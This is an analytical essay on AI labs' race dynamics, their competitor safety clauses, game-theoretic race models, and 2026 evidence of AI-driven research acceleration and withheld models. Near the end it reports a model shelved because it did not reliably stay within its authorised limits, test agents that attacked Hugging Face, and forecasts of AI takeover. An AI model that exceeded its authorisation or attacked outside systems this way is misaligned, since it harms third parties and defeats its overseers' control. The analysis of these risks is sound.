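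ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* reports that SSI's founders vowed not to let product cycles distract them and to insulate safety work from short-term commercial pressure. This is almost the reverse of OpenAI's approach. If OpenAI is right that a lab learns safety by putting each system into use, SSI would have the least practice when it faced its hardest problem, and the public would have no chance to adapt. But a lab that never launches a product can't set off another rush like the one after ChatGPT, though it still competes for researchers, chips and investors.

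Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches* (2024) quotes the SSI founders' plan to improve capabilities "as fast as possible", on condition that safety stayed ahead throughout. The pace therefore depends on how quickly safety methods improve. If SSI could double its models' capabilities every six months, but its safety methods could handle a doubling only once a year, it would have to halve its pace. The founders didn't explain how they would measure whether safety was ahead, and with no public product, outsiders would have little to check.

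SSI was more open than any other lab about wanting to move fast, but it did not argue that moving fast was safer. Its founders hoped to "scale in peace", which suggests they saw competition as a distraction rather than their reason to hurry.

In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance. He thought people find very powerful AI hard to imagine and need to see it before they will take it seriously. He also gave a practical reason, that timelines might turn out to be long. He still saw the advantage of staying out of the daily market competition, and he said that even a straight shot would involve some gradual release at the end. He had changed his view of what SSI should show the public and when, but he didn't claim that AGI should arrive sooner. He guessed that AI able to learn as well as a person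 was 5 to 20 years away.

### xAI and Meta

Elon Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. At its public launch in July, he said that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. In June 2025, he said that AI was coming whether or not he took part, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Although he said he preferred a slower pace, xAI trained large models as fast as it could.

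Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a July 2025 letter that superintelligence was in sight and that the rest of the decade would probably decide whether it gave individuals more power or replaced much of society. Meta had released many of its models for anyone to download, but he wrote that it would now need to be careful about which ones it shared. That September he said on a podcast that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk because Meta could miss out on superintelligence if it came early. That is a reason for Meta to hurry, but it doesn't make an earlier arrival better for anyone else.

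### Where the labs stood by the end of 2025

| Lab or leader | Gradual release | Earlier AGI | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's 2023 footnote | In favour | Safer, because it makes a slow takeoff likelier | Endorses shorter timelines |
| OpenAI, 2025 statement | In favour, with limits for dangerous models | Expected soon, with no claim that sooner is safer | Takes no position |
| Anthropic | Wary in 2022, openly competitive by 2024 | Might prefer slower progress | Accepts speed for research and influence |
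| Google DeepMind, 2025 paper | Not the main subject | Plausible by 2030, with no stated preference | Takes no position |
| Hassabis | Would have kept AI in the lab for longer | Would probably have come later | Opposes speed, but competes |
| Safe Superintelligence | Against it in 2024, partly in favour by late 2025 | Wanted as fast as safety allows | Takes no position on whether sooner is safer |
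| Musk, for xAI | No detailed case | Would have paused if he could | Accepts speed in order to take part |
| Zuckerberg, for Meta | Shares many models, more selectively from 2025 | Wants Meta ready in case it comes early | Accepts speed in order to compete |

If all the labs agreed to slow down, Anthropic, Hassabis and Musk should welcome it, going by their own statements, and Zuckerberg would lose his main reason to hurry. SSI's founders gave no reason for speed that depended on rivals, so they might carry on as before. Altman's 2023 argument is compatible with a slowdown close to AGI but not with a long wait before it, and it is unclear from OpenAI's 2025 statement whether the company still agreed with him.

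## Competition and the labs' safety rules, January 2025 to February 2026

By early 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published safety rules that take their rivals' actions into account, and Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause. In 2013, three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had used a simple model to show how competition can push even labs that fear a disaster towards weaker rules.

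### How a close race makes caution expensive

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. A winner that chose 0.6 has a 60 percent chance of success and a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster.

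Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between teams. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 0.5, the leader can set its safety level as high as 0.6 without being overtaken. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, and winning at that level is worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same (0.6 × 0.5), so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the second team could win with a safety level of just under 0.5, and would prefer that to the 0.4 it would get from losing.

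The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, halving the lead halves the safety level. In the model, the leader uses its whole lead for caution, though a real company could use it to increase profit.

More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If each team's capability is a random draw from the same range, the leader is ahead by a third of the range on average when there are two teams, but only a sixth when there are five. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 2:

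| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing teams' capabilities raises the risk because teams can see when cutting corners would benefit them. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety until the rival has no reason to overtake it. But if skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for every team to know all teams' capabilities than to know only its own. Extra teams can also slightly reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

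The percentages aren't forecasts, but the model is useful for seeing what raises or lowers risk. It has no dates, so it can't show directly whether AGI should come early or late. In the model, timing matters only if it changes the number of teams, the gaps between them or how much they dislike losing.

The teams also can't make agreements, which may be why ignorance looks beneficial. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. A company has little reason to keep slowing down if it can't tell whether its rival is doing the same. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

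Models also differ on whether a large enough danger would stop a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, high risk rules out racing, while low risk allows it to continue forever. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that players race however large the catastrophe would be. If a company expects to face the same danger whoever wins, that danger doesn't affect its decision, and only the disadvantage of coming second matters. Whether a company races therefore depends largely on whether it believes its restraint would make anyone safer.

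### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's release dates

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. According to BGR, DeepSeek reported in its research paper that R1 cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent to train its reasoning model, o1, and shares in several large technology companies fell sharply. OpenAI had learned that it had another serious rival, which was closer than many people had thought.

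Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) reports that on 28 January Altman called R1 impressive, welcomed the competition and promised to "pull up some releases". He added that OpenAI would mostly continue with its research roadmap.

In his post, Altman promised to release models to customers sooner, which needn't affect when OpenAI trained them. BGR guessed that he meant o3, which the company had already unveiled. The post is good evidence that a rival could lead OpenAI to change its release dates within days, but weak evidence that R1 brought AGI any closer. Altman didn't claim that faster releases would be safer, and an earlier launch leaves less time to test a finished model.

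### Shorter safety tests

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous capabilities. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reports that the company used to allow months. The Financial Times report relied on eight people familiar with the matter. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), they also said the tests had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called this reckless and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

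City AM contrasts those few days with the six months that OpenAI allowed for GPT-4. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI also used those six months for safety research and improving GPT-4, and because a small update to a familiar model needs less testing than a new model. But the testers presumably knew this and were still worried.

When a reporter asked about the Financial Times report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's new safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated four days after the report, gives a technical reason for quicker tests. Advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve models with less training than before, so it could release them more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. Experts would periodically carry out slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests were measuring the right things.

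Automated tests can't replace every slow test. To find out whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, researchers may have to watch people working in a laboratory. Anthropic (2026) supported an extensive trial of this kind, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Labs could wait for each study to finish before releasing a stronger model, but a lab that did so alone would fall behind its competitors.

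Labs also launched models before publishing safety reports on them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The labs may have tested these models before launch, but outsiders couldn't use unpublished results to object to their release.

### What OpenAI would do if a rival were careless

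OpenAI's April 2025 framework contains a competitor clause, a passage that lets a lab relax a safeguard, or not pause, because its rivals don't have that safeguard or haven't paused. The framework has two danger levels. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards during its development.

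The clause applies if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously. It could then lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, but only if doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it publicly acknowledged the change, and its safeguards remained more protective than the other developer's. It would also have to share information to support that last claim.

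These conditions prevent OpenAI from being the first to weaken its safeguards, but they do less to stop it from following another lab. Suppose OpenAI's model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that refuses half of them. OpenAI could drop to 60 percent and still be the more protective of the two. It could also argue that it had hardly increased the overall risk, because anyone it helped could already have gone to the rival. That argument becomes easier to make as the rival becomes more careless.

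Outside the clause, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the existing risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when they judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce when this risk decided their judgement. Coggins and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* that the framework doesn't guarantee any safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advisers' recommendations, although a board committee oversees its decisions.

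Under the framework, OpenAI treats very fast progress as a danger. If a model could sustain five times the 2024 pace of improvement for several months, OpenAI would classify it as Critical and halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards such a model needs. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't want speed for its own sake. But the competitor clause covers Critical systems too, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether a rival's recklessness could shorten the halt.

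### How Google DeepMind counts rivals' models

Google DeepMind's rules make rivals' behaviour part of the ordinary test, so they have no separate emergency clause. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September, covers models that could help people cause severe harm with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. When judging whether it can release one, Google may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are just as capable and have few protections. A model's protection against theft can count as adequate if it matches what other companies give similar models.

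Google doesn't promise to announce when this reasoning has affected a decision, or to keep its protections against misuse stronger than a rival's. OpenAI's clause is stricter on both points. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) kept the test.

Google's reason is that some precautions do little good unless everyone takes them. If thieves can steal an equally powerful model from another lab, better security at Google protects almost nobody. Google DeepMind (2025) called this a "collective-action problem" in February 2025, when it released an earlier version of the rules. In that version, the company warned that its own adoption of the rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The introduction to the September version omits the warning but still describes these precautions as effective only if all the relevant companies take them. The February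 rules also allowed for pausing deployment or further development if no adequate safeguard was ready.

The argument about added risk works much better for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who can get help from one model gains little from a second. But if two labs each run an AI with an independent 5 percent chance of escaping control, the second lab nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes, to almost 10 percent. Google's September 2025 rules seem to reflect this difference. For models that could automate AI research, they don't list rivals' models among the considerations for release or wide internal use, although they still allow the comparison for security against theft. OpenAI's clause applies to AI self-improvement in the same way as to weapons and hacking.

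### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had made the firmest promise of the three. Its earlier rules committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026 it replaced those rules with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

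Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the main reason, which is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but it was changing the rule because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

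An appendix sets out three cases, and in two of them Anthropic must still delay. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
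- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

The first case is close to Scott Alexander's idea that a careful lab should build up a lead and use it to delay just before AI becomes dangerous. If Anthropic were six months ahead and thought a two-month lead was no longer significant, it could wait about four months.

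The appendix includes no promise to delay in a close race with even one careless rival. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader cuts the most corners when the race is close. The second case also becomes less likely as the field grows, because it requires every competitor near the threshold to be careful. If each had a 90 percent chance of having strong safeguards, independently of the others, the chance that all of them did would be 73 percent with three competitors and 35 percent with ten. Anthropic also needs to know what its rivals are doing, and it expects that it often won't know.

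In a close race, Anthropic must still publish a report every three to six months on its models' risks and why the benefits justify them. If the argument relies heavily on risks that other labs would create anyway, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. These requirements are a real burden, but a much lighter one than a pause.

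Anthropic had other reasons for the change besides competition. It had found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a danger level, so its test results were weak evidence for persuading other companies and governments to act. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for any one company, since RAND had concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have nominally kept its pledge by defining the higher levels so they were easy to meet, and it deserves some credit for not doing that.

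The old rules had also prompted rivals to write similar frameworks and, by Anthropic's account, led the company to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons.

Critics thought Anthropic had given up the part of its pledge that mattered. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member said the company no longer wanted to be "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but such a pledge is meant to hold when breaking it becomes tempting. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, argued that Anthropic had clearly presented the earlier rules as unconditional. If Anthropic had only meant to pause when others did, the commenter wrote, it could have said so at the start. The appendix on competitors was still in Anthropic's rules in July 2026.

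### Whether pausing alone would backfire

The labs' argument is plausible, but it holds only if rivals can overtake a lab that pauses and are less careful than that lab. Any lab can believe that its competitors are less careful, but the labs can't all be right about this.

*Racing to the Precipice* doesn't cover a leader that always refuses to cut corners, but its scoring rules imply what would happen. In the earlier example, the leader was 0.3 ahead with an enmity of 0.5, and the chance of disaster was 40 percent. If that leader insists on complete safety and has only one rival, the rival can win with a safety level of just under 0.7. The leader loses, but the chance of disaster falls to about 30 percent, because the rival no longer has to cut as many corners to win.

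Adding a third team, 0.1 behind the second, reverses the result. The second and third teams are then in a close race, the winner can keep a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. So a careful leader that drops back may reduce the risk somewhat if it has one rival behind it, but increase it a lot if several rivals are close together. The labs' reason for not pausing alone gets stronger as the field becomes more crowded, even if all the rivals dislike disaster equally.

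Refusing to pause can also lead competitors to speed up. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that people who favour racing treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their view, supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and ignore that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

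A conditional promise can reduce this problem. "We will wait if you wait" gives a rival a reason to be careful, which neither an unconditional pause nor an unconditional sprint does. Anthropic's second case is a promise of this kind, under which Anthropic would not want to hurry if everyone else credibly slowed down. OpenAI's and Google's clauses describe how a rival's carelessness could weaken a safeguard, but contain no offer to pause if a rival shows restraint. In all three sets of rules, though, speed is something competition forces on a careful lab, and none of them includes an argument that AGI would be safer if it came sooner.

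### The frontier in 2023 and 2026

Altman argued in 2023 that an early AGI would make coordination easier, partly because there would be few labs to coordinate. The next three years are a rough test of whether waiting made coordination harder.

METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted three companies with detailed safety policies in the 2024 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and twelve by December 2025 in a later edition. The twelve included Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company. There is no agreed list of frontier developers for both years.

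| | 2023 | By early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | A handful at the frontier, by Hadshar and Lintz's count | Larger, with twelve companies publishing safety policies |
| Nationality | All Western | American labs still prominent, with at least one serious Chinese competitor |
| Spacing | Months between leading American labs, and reputedly years between them and China | About four months between OpenAI's preview of o1 and DeepSeek's R1 |
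| Ease of spotting a large project | High, because training took so much computing power | Probably lower, if DeepSeek's account of its costs is right |

METR's figures are a better measure of how widely safety policies have spread than of how many labs are building frontier models. Some of the twelve companies weren't building the strongest models, and DeepSeek was missing from the list. OpenAI wrote in April 2025, though, that a growing number of labs were producing frontier models. The gap between o1 and R1 is only one comparison, and it may understate OpenAI's lead in unreleased models.

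*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were far from the frontier, probably because they lacked money and computing power. Cheaper training could therefore let developers who already wanted to build AGI reach the frontier, and some of them would be less careful than the labs of 2023.

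Coordination looks harder in 2026 than in 2023 on every row of the table, which is consistent with Altman's argument. But this doesn't show that waiting was the cause, because the labs hadn't been waiting. They had released ChatGPT and its successors and raised enormous sums, which showed everyone else what was worth building. In a slower race, DeepSeek might have had less to copy, and investors might have had less reason to fund new competitors.

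There were few labs in 2023, but they didn't reach an agreement then either. The leading developers didn't jointly accept the six-month pause proposed that March, and their leaders made their most serious calls for coordination only in autumn 2026, when the field was more crowded and the danger more obvious. A small field probably makes a deal easier to negotiate, but the labs also have to want one. The growth of the field was a good reason to seek an agreement early, but it is a much weaker reason to build AGI early, since the hurry to build it is part of what made the field grow.

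## Whether progress and deployment stayed gradual in 2026

Altman argued in 2023 that an early start would make a slow takeoff more likely. By autumn 2026 AI was still improving in fairly small steps, but at Anthropic the steps were coming about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic also had several models stronger than anything the public could use.

### What the public models show

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score had risen about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Using data through September 2026, Epoch estimated the rate at about 14 points a year. On this index, progress sped up once and has been steady since.

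Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. These models gave labs a new way to turn computing power into better answers. Such a discovery can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research, and the pace need not keep rising afterwards.

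METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least" 16 hours that spring. Anthropic quotes METR as saying that this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

When a model passes nearly all the tests, its limit could be slightly or far beyond them. The newsletter Understanding AI had already raised this problem with Opus 4.6, which solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration over the previous few months was real or a statistical artifact. METR also studies how much AI speeds up software developers, but many of them now run several agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) at once. METR (2026) explains that this makes it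 harder to measure how long a single task takes.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam objects that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can grade, while real work is messier. He looked at the tasks that agents completed inside OpenAI with 80 percent success. Their length grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied, and more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because it hadn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, so the two sides are partly describing different companies.

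### The pace inside Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, and interviewed about 15 people. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

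METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it had lasted. METR guessed that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

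There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much on trust. But according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the researchers simply found what they were looking for.

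In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. In thezvi's view, those models rule out a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate, though someone could still argue for that from the public models alone. The unreleased models could also explain why the Epoch index looked steady while Anthropic was speeding up.

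Mythos Preview was a noticeable but not enormous jump. It scored 5.8 points above the trend on Anthropic's index, which had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, so it came about five months early. By comparison, the two-year halt with stockpiled chips described earlier would end in a jump worth 24 months of normal progress. Progress at Anthropic therefore still looks fairly continuous, though much faster.

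Anthropic was slow to conclude that it had sped up this much. Its safety rules include a threshold for when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on this risk and didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence, and had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

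In August, Anthropic still thought its models were below the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met it. Zinner points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

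If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic took almost four months to say so. At twice the old pace, that delay covered as much progress as nearly eight months would have before. A slow takeoff is supposed to give people time to respond to warnings, but they spend some of that time working out whether there has been a warning.

### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

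The labs' figures for AI's contribution vary widely because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 3.1 to 1 at OpenAI, August 2026 | Hours that agents ran, compared with hours that people worked |
| 26 percent at Anthropic, August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February | Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models |
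| 8 times at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Code merged per day, compared with 2021 to 2024 |
| 12 times at Anthropic, October 2026 | How much more productive staff felt with the best internal model |
| About 2 times at Anthropic, October 2026 | METR's estimate of the pace at which models improved |

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the first figure as more than three days of research output for every day that people work. But OpenAI was counting how long its agents ran, and an agent can run all night on an experiment that produces no useful information.

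METR treated the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence because it came from informal Slack polls that Anthropic employees answered without much thought. Even if their answers were right, Anthropic as a whole wouldn't be moving twelve times as fast. If AI makes half of a project twelve times faster but not the other half, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the slower work at Anthropic now includes human code review, which can't keep up with the amount of code Claude writes.

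Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold increase in code implies for researchers' productivity. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, and used several standard economic models of how coding contributes to research. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could produce. Others at METR disagreed. AI-written code could easily be wordier than human-written code, in which case the true gain would be smaller.

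People still do the work that would matter most in a takeoff. In OpenAI's data, planning what to research makes up a very small share of what agents write. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since counting began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting them, though METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

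### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

A lab can double its pace with AI's help and then stay at the new pace. For a fast takeoff, each improvement must speed up the next one enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models recursive self-improvement as a set of feedback loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities.

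Suppose the feedback loop's strength is 0.4, so a 10 percent improvement in AI leads to a further 4 percent. That leads to another 1.6 percent, then 0.64 percent, and so on, for a total of about 17 percent. The loop makes the original improvement larger, but each round adds less until the effect dies away. If the strength were above 1, each round would add more than the one before, and progress would keep accelerating without any further push.

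Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggested that the loops weren't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but that they seemed to be getting stronger. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the example above, that would put its current strength at only 0.1 to 0.2, so the original 10 percent would grow to at most 12.5 percent. He admits that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

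Strengthening the loop has a larger effect when the loop is already strong. In the example, going from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the total from 17 percent to 20 percent, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it from 50 percent to 100 percent. A loop could therefore strengthen for years with little visible effect on the pace of progress, then speed it up greatly and quite suddenly. People would expect to see steady progress before a slow takeoff, but they might also see it shortly before a fast one.

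The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic's pace could level off once AI has taken over the easier work and left the rest to people. METR saw no serious shortage of algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the review and wasn't confident in this conclusion.

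*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog noahpinion, summarises other arguments on both sides. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each advance in AI has required more research spending than the last, and conclude that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went very quickly from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems. He thinks both fields have many fairly easy discoveries left for someone persistent enough to look for them.

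Patel's comparison is less convincing for experiments that need a lot of computing power, because an AI system can't train a thousand frontier models as easily as it can try a thousand proofs. It is more convincing for improvements that researchers can test on small models, but it isn't clear how much of AI progress comes from such improvements.

METR's report still changed many forecasts. Thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic test for a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Thezvi puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration can greatly change when such a system arrives.

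Takeoff could be short even if the loop never becomes strong enough to sustain itself. In the earlier example from Davidson's model, doubling the pace would shorten takeoff from 3.4 years to 1.7. That might still be slow by some definitions, but it wouldn't give a legislature much time to pass a law and see how it worked.

### Models that labs kept from the public

Anthropic's largest recent gains were in models it hadn't released, so the public experienced AI progress less gradually than the lab did. Labs had sensible reasons for holding models back in 2026, but those reasons applied to some dangers better than others.

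In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, mainly because it feared that attackers would use the model's hacking ability. Such a restriction gives defenders time to find and fix flaws in their software before criminals can search for them with the same tool. The public got Claude Opus 4.7 instead, which scored about 1 point above the old trend on Anthropic's index, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. The difference equals roughly four months of progress at the old rate.

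OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Kahn reports that it was the first model the company had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Selected organisations began getting access on 3 September, and OpenAI planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI was already running experiments with Astra-class models by 20 July, at least six weeks before its first customers could use one.

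OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

Restricting access to Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra directly reduced the main danger, which was what customers might do with them. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the danger was what the model itself might do. Keeping such a model from customers limits how many copies run and what they can reach, but it doesn't protect the lab or anyone the model can reach from inside the lab. The agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's own tests.

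By November, Anthropic had three unreleased models that were better than any available to the public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that one finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. The oldest had therefore been finished for three to four months when METR published its report, though one of the three may have been Mythos 5.2, which was released within days of the report.

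That four-month wait was shorter than GPT-4's, which was about seven months from the end of its main training to its release, but at 1.9 times the old pace, four months contain about as much progress as seven or eight did before. The unreleased models were also more useful to the lab that had them. GPT-4 could do little of OpenAI's research in 2022, while Anthropic's staff reported a productivity gain from their best internal model twice as large as the one they had reported from Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

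AI progress can be gradual for a lab but abrupt for the public if the lab releases only some of its models. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every two months, each 5 points stronger than the last. If it releases every model, the lab and the public both adjust to AI in 5-point steps. If it releases only every third model, its researchers still adjust in 5-point steps, but schools, employers and regulators face one 15-point step every six months.

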